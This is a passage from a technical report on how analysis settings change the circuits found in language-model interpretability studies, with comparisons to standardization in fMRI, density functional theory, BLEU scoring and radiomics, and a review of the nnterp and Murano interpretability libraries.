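Two of the ablation methods don't use corrupted prompts, so there are 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations of ablation and corruption. The plan therefore called for 7 × 22 × 2 × 5 = 1,540 searches. Each search had 12 combinations of metric and threshold, making 18,480 specifications in total.

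All 220 searches using one of the seven objectives stopped with an error inside the library, where the code computes a squared error against a whole-number target. AutoCircuit's documentation lists this objective, and IOI is the library's standard example task. Mahale didn't fix the bug because the library itself was under test, leaving 15,840 specifications in the study. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the threshold, and the other 7,561 each produced a circuit.

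A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a provider might file. The main version of the statement gives the layers where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late) and the circuit's size (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale did not use a language model for this step because variation in its output would have mixed with variation in the circuits.

### The flip rate

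The flip rate is the probability that two specifications, picked at random, lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here N is the number of specifications and n_c is the number that produce statement c. Suppose five analysts study a model, and three report "early layers" and two report "late layers". Of the ten possible pairs of analysts, three agree on "early" and one on "late", so the other six disagree and the flip rate is 60%. The formula gives the same answer: 1 − (3 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(5 × 4) = 0.6.

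The flip rate in Mahale's study was 73.2%. The specifications produced nine different statements, so the highest possible rate was about 89%. The most common statement, a distributed circuit in early layers, came from 41.1% of specifications, and the next most common, a sparse circuit in late layers, came from 28.5%. Mahale proposed that a statement is fit to file only if at least 80% of specifications produce it, or 90% or 95% under stricter tolerances. Even the most common statement was far below all three thresholds.

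The size classes explain only some of the flips. The flip rate stayed between 70% and 77% with different class boundaries, and fell to 57.3% when the statement left out size. Even the simplest statement for a person affected by a decision, which had only two possible forms, flipped in 39.5% of pairs.

Mahale also asked what would happen if a standards body fixed one setting and left the rest open:

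| Setting fixed | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

Mahale concludes that fixing any single setting would not solve the problem, and the table supports this. But a real standard would probably fix several settings together. In the same study, the particular combination of ablation method and corrupted prompt accounted for 78.8% of the variance in circuit size (on a log scale), so the effect of fixing both can't be inferred from fixing either one alone.

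### The effect of circuit size

Circuit size was an outcome of the study rather than a setting. The accepted circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, almost a third of the model's edges, and this variation affects nearly every pooled number.

The median overlap between two circuits was 4%, but a difference in size limits how much two circuits can overlap. A circuit of 10 edges can't have an overlap of more than 0.1% with one of 10,000, even if it lies entirely inside it. From Mahale's counts, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47% of all pairs, which limits their overlap to 4%. The median would have been close to 4% even if every small circuit had been part of every much larger one, so it doesn't show that the searches found almost unrelated parts of the model.

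The next table compares flip rates among circuits with the same number of edges, including random circuits drawn from the whole model.

| Edges | Circuits found | Flip rate | Flip rate of random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
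| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Comparing only circuits of equal size lowers the overall flip rate from 73.2% to 27.5%, and also dropping size from the statement lowers it to 27.1%. Random circuits average 42.3% in the equal-size comparison, so the discovered circuits are more stable than chance. Without the size restriction, random circuits look more stable, with a flip rate of 67.7% against 73.2%. Mahale reports both comparisons and warns that other multiverse studies could make the same mistake if their specifications select objects of different sizes.

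Once the random circuits reach 1,000 edges, they touch all 156 of the model's attention heads and MLP layers, so the program prints the same statement for each of them. The perfect agreement among the largest discovered circuits may be equally uninformative.

This also makes the 27% average hard to interpret. It gives every pair equal weight, so the two most common circuit sizes dominate. Circuits of 10 edges supply 53% of the pairs and have a flip rate of 45%, while circuits of 10,000 edges supply 36% and have a flip rate of zero. Without the two largest sizes, the average rises to about 45%. That is probably closer to the rate that matters, because a circuit with 5,000 edges is hardly an explanation anyone could read.

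The two most common statements, which Mahale says contradict each other, conflict less than they first appear to. The 2,692 largest circuits must account for most of the "early layers, distributed" statements, while the "late layers, sparse" ones come from much smaller circuits. The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues described by hand runs through early, middle and late layers, so a short list of its strongest edges could be mostly in late layers even if a longer list were mostly in early ones.

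### Which settings belong in the comparison

Mahale's threshold rule rejected very different shares of the specifications under the four metrics:

| Metric | What it measures | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | How much removing the circuit harms the model | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | How far the circuit's output probabilities are from the model's | 63.0% |
| Logit difference | How strongly the circuit prefers the correct name | 67.9% |
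| Sufficiency | How well the circuit does the task alone | 77.9% |

As a result, 52% of the accepted circuits came from comprehensiveness instead of the planned 25%. The 59.4% flip rate that remains when the metric is fixed depends even more on comprehensiveness, because it counts only pairs with the same metric, and about 77% of those pairs use comprehensiveness.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also measure different things. Comprehensiveness tests whether a circuit's edges are necessary for a task, while sufficiency tests whether those edges can perform it alone. Ten edges may pass the first test and fail the second. In Del Giudice and Gangestad's terms, the two metrics are not equivalent options, so two analysts who chose different ones would be answering different questions rather than disagreeing. Holding the metric constant would give a fairer figure, but even that figure would be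 lopsided because comprehensiveness dominates.

Mahale calls the measured flip rate a lower bound because AutoCircuit lacks some defensible methods, such as the optimal ablation that Li and Janson proposed, but adding a method could also lower the rate if it led to the most common statement. The flip rate describes one list of options, and its narrow 95% interval of 72.5% to 73.8% reflects only the number of specifications on that list. Neither measures how the rate would vary across other models or tasks. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared.

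### Different circuits, same behavior

Disagreement about edges might not matter if the different circuits do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found evidence that they do in a copying task. The model sees a sequence of unrelated words, such as A B C D, followed by distractors and then A B C, and has to continue with D. The researchers kept the task and the software settings fixed and changed only how common the words were. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using three datasets for each of five conditions (four frequency bands and a mixed control).

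Circuits for rare and common words had different edges, and so did circuits for words in the same frequency band. In the largest model (1.4 billion parameters), the average overlap was 38.5% within a band and 36.6% between bands. Only 21% to 27% of the edges recurred in all three searches on the same band. Even so, a circuit found with one dataset was almost exactly as accurate on another dataset from the same band.

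Makou and colleagues then took the edges found in all five conditions and added the edges specific to one band. If the added edges were specialized, they should have raised accuracy most on that band. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the same tests did detect a difference between the circuits.

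However, the circuits weren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with common words were 71.7% accurate on rare words, while circuits found with rare words were 92.1% accurate on common ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. The ablation method may also have mattered. In the largest model, the extra edges helped other bands 66% as much as their own under mean ablation, compared with 97% under resample ablation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

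Mahale recognized this study as the strongest objection to the flip rate and answered it with a measure of agreement called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Pairs of Mahale's circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts. Equally accurate but unrelated circuits would have agreed this way on about 59.7%, so kappa was only 0.015. Mahale concluded that the circuits didn't share a mechanism.

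But the smallest circuits were right on only about 51% of prompts. If being right means preferring the correct name to the other one, their accuracy was close to chance, and the results of two circuits at chance will be uncorrelated whatever the model does. A third of all the accepted circuits had just 10 edges. Many probably passed only because comprehensiveness doesn't require a circuit to work on its own.

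The agreement figures in the copying study have the opposite weakness. Outside the smallest model, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, but unrelated circuits with the same average accuracy (88% to 96%) would agree on roughly 79% to 92% by chance. Makou and colleagues provide better evidence by showing that edges found on one band also help on the others.

The two studies can therefore both be right about their own circuits. Makou and colleagues compared circuits that did the task well and came from one algorithm with fixed settings, while Mahale included every circuit that any accepted combination produced. A provider would want to file a circuit that is both accurate and small enough to read, and the flip rate among such circuits is the key missing number. Even if all such circuits did the same computation, two providers could still file different statements about where it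 happens.

### Keeping the edges that recur

One response is to run the search many times and keep the edges that recur. *CIRCUS* (2026) describes a method that counts how often each edge appears across a family of settings and sorts the edges into core, contingent and noise. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a similar method that varies the data, running any discovery algorithm on random subsets of the examples to give guarantees about stability.

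These methods also require choosing a cutoff. In the largest model that Makou and colleagues studied, the edges found in all five conditions retained only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Including edges found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all the rest. The choice between edge and node ablation mattered just as much, as it had for the IOI circuit. With node ablation, the accuracy of the circuit limited to edges found in all five conditions rose by 85 percentage points.

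## How other fields standardized the numbers their software produces

In 2012, a brain imaging researcher analyzed the data from one experiment using thousands of combinations of settings, long before anyone did the same with circuits. Researchers in brain imaging, materials simulation, machine translation and medical imaging have since tried to make the output of different programs comparable. They used four methods: a common pipeline, a comparison between programs, a reference implementation that prints its settings, and a set of agreed correct values.

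### 6,912 ways to analyze one brain imaging experiment

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain, called voxels. A voxel counts as active if its signal differs significantly between two conditions, such as moving and holding still. Before testing this, researchers correct for head movement, fit each person's brain to a common template and blur the images to reduce noise. Each step has several accepted methods.

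*On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds* (Carp, 2012) reanalyzed a published experiment in which people had to hold back a movement when they got a signal to stop. Carp varied ten analysis steps on which published studies differ, with two to four options each, which gave 6,912 pipelines. He then corrected each result in five different ways for the large number of voxels tested, which produced 34,560 maps of brain activity.

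No voxel was active in every map, and 90.3% of voxels were active in at least one. The second figure overstates the disagreement, because a voxel counted even if it was active in only one of the 34,560 maps. A spot in the right temporal lobe was active in 93% of the maps, and one in the right inferior frontal gyrus, a region that earlier work had linked to stopping, was active in 77%. Carp concluded that the original findings largely held up. Their exact location was far less certain, since the strongest activity in the left hemisphere fell in 672 different places depending on the pipeline.

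All five correction methods were meant to keep the false positive rate at 5%, but the share of the brain they marked as active in a typical map ranged from 0.16% to 12.8%.

Real studies varied almost as much as Carp's artificial ones. In an earlier survey of 241 published fMRI papers, Carp counted 207 different combinations of design and analysis steps. Carp mentioned keeping the software's default settings as one remedy. This would give researchers less room to pick the analysis with the nicest result, but Carp warned that the defaults might not be the best settings.

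### The default threshold in FSL

Many fMRI researchers test clusters of neighboring voxels instead of single voxels. The software first keeps every voxel whose p-value is below a cutoff called the cluster-defining threshold. It then joins neighboring voxels into clusters and reports the clusters that are larger than expected by chance.

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, tested how often the three most common packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, report a cluster when there is nothing to find. They took scans of 396 healthy people at rest, analyzed them as if the people had been doing a task, and looked for differences between two groups drawn at random. Any difference was a false positive, and about 50 of every 1,000 analyses should have found one. The default threshold was 0.001 in SPM and 0.01 in FSL, and AFNI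 had no default.

With a threshold of 0.01, the false-positive rate reached 60% instead of 5%. *Cluster failure* (2016), the journal version, covers 3 million analyses and reports rates of up to 70%. At a threshold of 0.001, the rates were much closer to 5%, though usually still above it. Testing voxels one at a time kept the rate within 5% but was often too cautious.

The problem came mainly from the packages' assumption that the similarity between two points in the brain falls off with distance along a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve. In real scans it falls off more slowly, so large clusters arise by chance more often than the formulas predict. A lenient threshold lets clusters grow large, which probably explains why the 0.01 threshold did so much worse. A permutation test avoids the assumption by shuffling the group labels many times to see what cluster sizes chance produces. It gave a false-positive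 rate of about 5% when comparing two groups.

News reports concentrated on a different fault, a bug that had been in AFNI for 15 years. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2017) explain in *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al* that they looked into AFNI's code because its false positive rate in one comparison was 23% to 31%, while SPM and FSL stayed between 13% and 20%. Fixing the bug lowered the rate only from 31.0% to 27.1% at the lenient threshold and from 11.5% to 8.6% at the strict one. They also conceded that quoting the 70% was too pessimistic, since it was the highest rate from any combination of settings and data.

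They had to correct a larger exaggeration too. The 2016 article seemed to cast doubt on some 40,000 studies, which was roughly the whole fMRI literature. In the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols regretted the number and worked out a better one. Of 40,000 papers, about 80% contained data. Of those, 59% corrected for multiple tests, 79% of the corrected ones tested clusters, and 24% of these used a threshold of 0.01 or more lenient:

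40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600

The journal at first declined to print a correction, saying that it changed an interpretation and not a fact, but then agreed. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) lowered the estimate to about 2,500 of 23,000 papers. These papers aren't necessarily wrong, because a strong effect would survive a stricter test. Nichols estimated that another 13,000 papers had made no correction for multiple tests.

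The blog post also contains some of the best evidence from any field on what defaults do to research practice. It breaks down 480 studies, from an earlier survey of papers published in 2010 and 2011, by software and threshold. These are the shares for the three main packages:

| Threshold | SPM (default 0.001) | FSL (default 0.01) | AFNI (no default) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.01 | 3% | 13% | 16% |
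| 0.01 | 7% | 65% | 16% |
| 0.005 | 16% | 1% | 42% |
| 0.001 | 69% | 16% | 23% |
| Below 0.001 | 5% | 4% | 4% |

About two thirds of SPM users and two thirds of FSL users used their package's default threshold, although the two defaults differ by a factor of ten. AFNI users, who had to choose a threshold, were more spread out. The packages were not assigned at random, so some of the gap could come from laboratories that preferred lenient thresholds for other reasons, or from what supervisors taught, but these probably don't explain most of it.

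AFNI's developers quickly added an option that replaces the Gaussian curve with a longer-tailed one, and a permutation-style test, which all three packages now support. Users changed their methods more slowly. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (Yeung, 2018) examined 388 papers from 2017. Only 23.1% of FSL studies that tested clusters used a threshold of 0.001 or stricter, compared with about 20% in the earlier survey. The share for SPM was 70.9%. Only 6 of the 270 cluster studies used a permutation test.

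Yeung concluded that practice hadn't changed, but the survey may have come too early to detect a change. It ended in July 2017, about a year after *Cluster failure* appeared, and many of the researchers it covered had probably finished their analyses before that paper came out. *Progression from mild cognitive impairment to dementia in Alzheimer's disease*, a more recent paper, follows the new practice. Its main analysis uses AFNI's longer-tailed option, as the developers recommend, with a threshold of 0.001.

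Flandin and Friston disputed that *Cluster failure* had found something new. In *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, they replied that the method fails only when the threshold is too lenient, and that the theory behind it had always implied this. That is a fair defense of the theory, but less so of a package that made 0.01 the default. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary also titled *Cluster failure*, pointed out that Eklund and colleagues had themselves relied on a default. They had resampled all the scans to 2 mm cubes, the standard setting, and the false positive rate depends heavily on cube size.

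The permutation test also sometimes failed when researchers tested a single group for activity instead of comparing two. Eklund and colleagues traced this to scan artifacts, especially around a large vein, that look like activity in the same place in many people. Comparing two groups cancels these artifacts out. For scans from one site, in Oulu, the error rate fell to 5% only after they retrained the cleaning software on that site's data.

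### Seventy teams and one dataset

Carp had combined the options mechanically, so the pipelines may have included some that no laboratory would use. *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020) describes a test with real laboratories, the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study (NARPS). Seventy teams received the same scans of 108 people making gambling decisions. They had up to 100 days to analyze the scans as they normally would and say whether the data supported each of nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions.

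No two teams used the same pipeline. On one hypothesis, 84.3% of teams reported a significant result. On each of three others, 5.7% did, and on the remaining five, between 21.4% and 37.1% did. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50%. By the flip rate that Mahale used for circuits, two randomly chosen teams would contradict each other 47% of the time on the most divisive hypothesis and 11% of the time on the least divisive.

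The teams' maps agreed more before thresholding. For each hypothesis, most of these maps belonged to one large group, in which the average correlation between two maps ranged from 0.44 to 0.85. The organizers suspected that the answers differed because the teams used different thresholds and defined the brain regions differently. But when the organizers applied one threshold method and one set of regions to every map, the answers varied about as much as before. A likely reason is that any sharp cutoff turns small differences between maps into opposite answers. Méloux and colleagues had the same problem with circuits, where the software has to keep or drop each edge.

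Combining the maps from all the teams gave significant activity for eight of the nine hypotheses. *Go Figure*, a paper on how neuroscientists display their results, says that people overwhelmingly cite NARPS as evidence of disagreement and neglect the agreement between the maps.

Some of the variation came from mistakes. For two of the hypotheses, seven teams had maps that were close to the reverse of everyone else's. At least four of those teams had used a statistical model that didn't separate the effect of a possible gain from general activity during the task. Counting how many teams disagree doesn't distinguish such errors from defensible choices.

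*fMRI data of mixed gambles* explains that the NARPS organizers published the scans in the Brain Imaging Data Structure (BIDS), a standard way to name and arrange the files of an imaging study. They also supplied a version prepared with fMRIPrep, a common pipeline for the early processing steps. BIDS specifies where a program will find the data and what each file contains, so software can run on a new dataset without manual sorting, but it doesn't specify how to analyze the data.

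About half of the teams (48%) used the fMRIPrep version, and this had no significant effect on whether they reported a positive result. The common pipeline may still have been useful, because the test didn't measure whether fMRIPrep users agreed more with each other, which is the more interesting question. Even if they did, they still had to choose a statistical model, a correction and a threshold after fMRIPrep had finished.

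Researchers in brain imaging have not yet solved this problem. According to *Exploring the impact of analysis software on task fMRI results*, earlier researchers found that a new version of one program raised some measurements of brain anatomy by more than 10%, so naming the software without its version isn't enough. *The Comet Toolbox* offers software for running multiverse analyses of brain networks, because researchers still worry about how much their analysis choices affect the results.

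### Comparing simulation codes on the same crystals

Materials scientists had an easier problem because their programs were supposed to give the same answer. They use density functional theory (DFT), a method from quantum mechanics, to calculate the energy of a crystal, and from that energy they predict properties such as stiffness. One part of the energy has no known exact formula, so they choose an approximation, called a functional. As *Density functional theory* (2022) explains, two programs with the same functional solve the same equations and ideally would agree. In practice their results can differ because they describe the electrons with different sets of mathematical functions and simplify the atoms in different ways.

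Lejaeghere, Van Speybroeck and colleagues (2012), in *Error estimates for solid-state density-functional theory predictions*, wanted to give anyone who uses such a prediction a justified estimate of its error. Some of that error could come from the program and not the theory, so they introduced a measure of the difference between two programs, Δ. Each program calculates the energy of a crystal at a range of volumes, which gives a curve with its minimum at the crystal's natural size. After lining up the two minima in energy, Δ is the root-mean-square gap between the curves:

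Δ = √( ∫ [E₁(V) − E₂(V)]² dV / (width of the volume range) )

Here E₁ and E₂ are the energies per atom from the two programs at volume V. If they differed by 3, 0 and 3 millielectronvolts (meV) at three volumes, Δ would be roughly √(18/3), or about 2.4 meV per atom. For comparison, the thermal energy of an atom at room temperature is around 25 meV.

The test set contained the natural crystal form of almost every element. Lejaeghere and colleagues used WIEN2k, a very accurate program, as the standard. VASP differed from it by an average of 1.9 meV per atom and GPAW by 3.3 when both used the settings for atoms their developers recommended.

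In 2016, Lejaeghere and a much larger group applied this measure to many more programs. The widely used ones gave essentially identical results, according to *Density functional theory*, which makes this the most reassuring of the four cases. The comparison also gave developers a benchmark, because they could run a new program on the same crystals and see how far off it was.

Δ compares the programs' results with each other, not with measurements of real crystals. If the functional is a poor approximation for some material, every program can agree to within 1 meV and still predict the wrong stiffness. Δ is therefore suitable for checking software, but a low Δ is not evidence that the prediction is correct.

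Agreement on one kind of calculation also doesn't guarantee agreement on others. The 2016 comparison used a common functional called PBE. Hybrid functionals add a term that is harder to compute, and programs approximate it differently. *Reproducibility of Hybrid Density Functional Calculations for Equation-of-State Properties and Band Gaps* (2022) therefore repeats the comparison with one hybrid functional, four programs and 20 compounds, and calls for a community-wide effort to cover the rest. *How to verify the precision of density-functional-theory implementations* (Bosoni, Beal and colleagues, 2023) proposes doing such checks with reproducible workflows that apply to any program. Scripted checks are easier to repeat after every new release than checks that need an expert for each program.

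A program that passes the Δ test with careful settings can still give a poor band gap, the energy that determines whether a material conducts electricity, if its settings are chosen carelessly. Many groups now run DFT on large numbers of materials with predefined workflows, where nobody adjusts the parameters for each material. Like software defaults, these workflows replace an expert's judgment about each case with one setting for all. Lu, Li and Reimers (2025), in *Reproducibility of high-throughput density-functional-theory calculations*, found that differences between such workflows affect the band gap. They recommend calculating each property on a structure optimized by the same procedure, and checking that the grid of points in the calculation is fine enough.

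### BLEU scores and their hidden settings

For many years, researchers in machine translation have compared systems mainly by one number, the BLEU score, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002. It measures how much of a system's output also appears in a human translation, the reference. *TensorBLEU* (2025) gives the formula as

BLEU = BP × exp( Σ wₙ log pₙ )

where pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference, usually for n from 1 to 4. The weights wₙ are normally equal, and BP is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

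The formula counts words, so the score depends on how the software splits text into words. Suppose the reference is "a low-cost plan" and the system writes "a low-cost idea". If "low-cost" is one word, two of the three words match, or 67%. If the software splits it at the hyphen, three of the four words in the same translation match, or 75%.

Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, measured the effect on real output by scoring one system with several common ways of splitting the text:

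| Processing of output and reference | German to English | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|
| A popular tokenizer, run by the user | 31.2 | 33.3 |
| The same, also splitting compounds | 31.7 | 33.3 |
| The official script of the field's annual competition | 33.0 | 32.0 |

The 1.8-point gap for German was the largest among 12 language directions, and the average gap was about 1 point. Post notes that researchers often report improvements smaller than this. The official script gave the highest score for German and the lowest for Russian, so nobody can convert old scores by adding a constant. Ignoring capital letters would raise the German score from 33.0 to 34.2.

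The number of references matters even more, because each extra one gives the output more chances to match. One English-to-Finnish system scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. Many researchers also didn't know that a popular English-to-German test set had two versions, one with 2,737 sentences and the other with 3,004.

Post tried to work out which scheme each of seven influential papers had used and couldn't tell for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Post had also made a mistake of this kind. An early version of a workflow processed the reference, which shifted scores by half a point.

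The solution was a small program, sacreBLEU. It downloads the standard test sets itself, so that users never touch the reference, and it always splits the text in the same way as the official script. It also prints a signature, a line of text that records the settings. One signature begins like this:

`BLEU+c.mixed+l.en-de+#.1`

This part means that capitalization affected the score, the text was translated from English to German, and each translation was compared with one reference. Later parts of the line identify the test set, the tokenization method and the sacreBLEU version. A researcher can paste the line into a paper without understanding every part.

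Post pointed to a precedent among researchers who build parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. They had faced similar questions, such as whether punctuation counts, and adopted one scoring program with a file of agreed answers to those questions. By Post's account, this let them compare scores safely for almost thirty years.

Three years later, Marie and colleagues (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, reviewed 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 to see how they reported scores. Two scores with the same sacreBLEU signature are comparable, but papers often left the signature out. Copying scores from earlier papers was rare before 2015 but became more common, and even in 2020 some papers that copied scores didn't use sacreBLEU. Some researchers compared their scores with published ones without knowing how the other team had split its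 text. Marie and colleagues showed on recent systems that normalizing the punctuation and splitting the text more aggressively was enough to raise BLEU by several points.

SacreBLEU solved the technical problem within about a year of Post naming it, but researchers still had to choose to use it and report its output. It has since become the accepted standard. *TensorBLEU*, which describes a faster program for computing scores while a model is still training, still calls sacreBLEU the "gold standard" for the final published score.

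### Reference values for medical images

Radiomics is the practice of computing many features from medical scans, such as the size, brightness and texture of a tumor, and using them to predict how a disease will develop. Different programs may compute different things under the same feature name. One cause, according to *Benchmarking features from different radiomics toolkits / toolboxes using Image Biomarkers Standardization Initiative* (2020), is that some programs rescale brightness using only the tumor and others use the whole image. The paper cites several comparisons in which values varied widely between programs because of differences in image preparation, parameters and code.

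Entropy, for example, is a common measure of how varied a region is. The software sorts the pixels into bins by brightness and calculates −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of pixels in each bin. If four pixels have brightness 1, 2, 3 and 10, bins of width 1 put each pixel in its own bin, and the entropy is 2. Bins of width 5 put the first three pixels in the same bin, and the entropy is 0.81. Two hospitals that use different bin widths could therefore report different entropies for the same tumor.

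The Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI), an independent international collaboration, set out to standardize the features that software computes from images. Its reference manual, *Image biomarker standardisation initiative* (2016), defines each feature and a standard sequence of steps for preparing the image. Each definition has a permanent four-character code for researchers to cite, because page and section numbers change between editions. The manual also gives reporting guidelines and ways to check software.

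Teams could still interpret the definitions differently, so the initiative also had them compute the features on shared data with their own programs. Where the results differed, the teams looked for the reason and tried again, until enough of them agreed to set a reference value. The initiative published the reference values in 2020, some for a digital phantom (a small artificial image) and others for a CT scan. A developer outside the initiative can run a program on the phantom and compare its results with the published values.

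Agreement between teams doesn't prove that a value is right, but most of these radiomics features have no correct value beyond the one a convention defines. Entropy with bins of width 5 is no truer than entropy with bins of width 1, so a convention is enough if everybody follows it. In brain imaging, by contrast, a cluster either reflects real activity or doesn't.

The initiative's later *Standardised convolutional filtering for radiomics* (2020) covers filters, which sharpen or blur an image before the software computes the features. Developers of at least some packages have adopted both sets of standards, and the *Reference Manual of MEDiml* (2026), for example, cites both. There seems to be less evidence than in brain imaging or translation on how often ordinary users check their software against the values or report their settings.

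The phantom also can't correct for differences that arise before the software runs. Hospitals scan patients with different machines and protocols, and doctors outline tumors differently. *Benchmarking features from different radiomics toolkits* lists both as sources of variation. Two programs that match every reference value will still give different feature values for the same patient if they start from different scans.

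### Comparing the four devices

| Device | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Common pipeline (fMRIPrep) | Differences in how laboratories prepare their data | Errors in the pipeline itself, and later choices |
| Comparison between programs (Δ) | Bugs and approximations that differ from program to program | Assumptions that all the programs share |
| Reference implementation with a signature (sacreBLEU) | Hidden settings, if papers print the signature | Scores from other tools, and badly chosen settings |
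| Reference values (IBSI) | Code that departs from the agreed definition | Differences in the input, and cases absent from the test data |

The history of *Cluster failure* illustrates the first two rows. Eklund and colleagues found the AFNI bug because they ran three packages on the same data and AFNI's results stood out. If every laboratory had used AFNI, there would have been nothing to compare it with. A common pipeline therefore makes results more alike but makes its own bugs harder to notice. All three packages assumed the Gaussian curve, however, so comparing them could not expose that error. To find it, Eklund and colleagues needed data with a known right answer, which in their case was that there was no effect. The compiled Tracr models and the artificial data in SynthSAEBench serve a similar purpose in interpretability.

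Reference values solve problems like the dispute over explained variance. The two activations near the start of this report could serve as a test case, since their error is 11% by one formula and 50% by the other. A program that was supposed to return 11% but returned 50% would fail the test. If each formula had had its own identifying code, as in the IBSI manual, readers would not have had to guess which one a paper meant.

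Reference values wouldn't have helped Marks and Bloom reconcile their losses. Both programs were correct and would have passed a check against them, but the texts differed in length. A signature that included the text length would have shown this difference in one line.

Zero and mean ablation measure different things, so none of the four devices can settle the choice between them. A standard can at most give each its own name and require papers to state which one they used.

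A standard can also keep a poor metric in use. Critics had attacked BLEU as a measure of translation quality since at least 2006, but Post set that argument aside to address how people report BLEU scores. According to Marie and colleagues, researchers had proposed at least 108 metrics that they claimed were better by 2021, but most papers still relied on BLEU. One reason is probably that a new metric has no published scores to compare with, while better reporting makes BLEU's published scores more useful for comparison.

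Counting shared words and phrases can favor a wrong translation over a correct one. If the reference is "the movie was boring", the translation "the film was dull" shares two of its four words with it and no two-word sequences. "The movie was not boring" means the opposite of the reference but scores higher on both counts, sharing four of its five words and two of its four two-word sequences. SacreBLEU would print the same signature for both translations.

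## Attempts to standardize interpretability software, 2025 to 2026

Interpretability researchers have recently begun to build their own standards. Some make interpretability code behave the same way on every model or computer, and others specify the tasks and scores used to compare methods.

### Uniform names for model parts

In Hugging Face's code, the same part of a model has different names in different architectures. For example, the list of layers is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama. TransformerLens's old loader used the same names across architectures but needed its own implementation of each one. NNsight, another library, runs the original code and keeps its names.

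The nnterp library (Dumas, 2025) runs on top of NNsight and gives model parts standard names without changing the code that computes them. The same expression, `model.layers_output[5]`, therefore works on more than 50 models. TransformerLens 3.0 took a similar approach five months later.

When a model loads, nnterp checks that each part's output has the expected shape, that interventions change the model's output, and that skipping layers works. If the researcher has asked for attention weights, it also checks that they add up to 1. Version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library changed what a layer returns in Llama and Qwen models. A layer had returned a short list whose first entry held the activations for every text in the batch. After the update, it returned the activations directly. An old script that used `output[0]` to get the first entry now got the activations of the first text only. A script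 for steering eight texts could steer just one, without an error message. According to Dumas, the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, and nnterp's checks caught it on the first day.

The checks are basic and can miss subtle bugs. Access to attention weights also depends on the name of a variable inside Hugging Face's code, so a new release can break it.

The library's helper for tracking answers counts the first token of each answer, with and without a leading space. For "London", it counts the fragment "Lon" as well as the whole word, although "Lon" could begin another word. A custom script that counts only the whole word would give a slightly different probability.

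Uniform names make it easier to run one analysis on several models, but the researcher still chooses the prompts, ablation and metric. Because nnterp keeps the original weights, an old script for direct logit attribution has to apply the final normalization's scale itself.

### Reusable pipelines

An experiment may need one library to record activations, another to run an SAE and a third to score the result. *MURANO* (Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that connects such libraries, including nnterp, NNsight and SAELens. A researcher lists the steps in order, and each step declares the results it needs and produces. Before running a step, Murano checks that the required results exist and have the right type. It also warns if two steps would save different results under the same name.

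Murano gives each part of a model a standard address. For example, `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` refers to the query of head 3 in layer 5 at the last token, which is the vector that determines where the head attends. This removes a common source of mistakes when researchers copy lists of heads between libraries.

One of its steps computes each component's contribution to a logit and reports how far the sum of the contributions is from the correct total. This check would catch the error in the earlier example of heads A and B.

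Other differences remain because the steps have settings too. The ablation step can replace activations with zeros, averages or activations from another input. The path patching step measures how one component affects another, and by default it includes the part of the effect that passes through MLP layers. Isolating the direct path requires setting `freeze_mlps=True`. Testing every head on the IOI task takes 17 statements in Murano and 35 in NNsight, but Murano's steps contain some of the choices a researcher would otherwise write out.

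Makou and colleagues tested Murano by reproducing parts of two studies. On the IOI task, they replaced each head's output at the last token with its output on a corrupted prompt. Replacing the outputs of the three name movers lowered the logit difference most, and replacing those of the two negative name movers raised it most, as Wang and colleagues had reported.

Patching the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name movers' queries lowered the logit difference for two name movers, by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between clean and corrupted prompts, but raised it for the third by 4.9%. Ablating all three name movers barely changed the logit difference, from 3.484 to 3.520. This is not very surprising, given the backup heads that Wang and colleagues had found.

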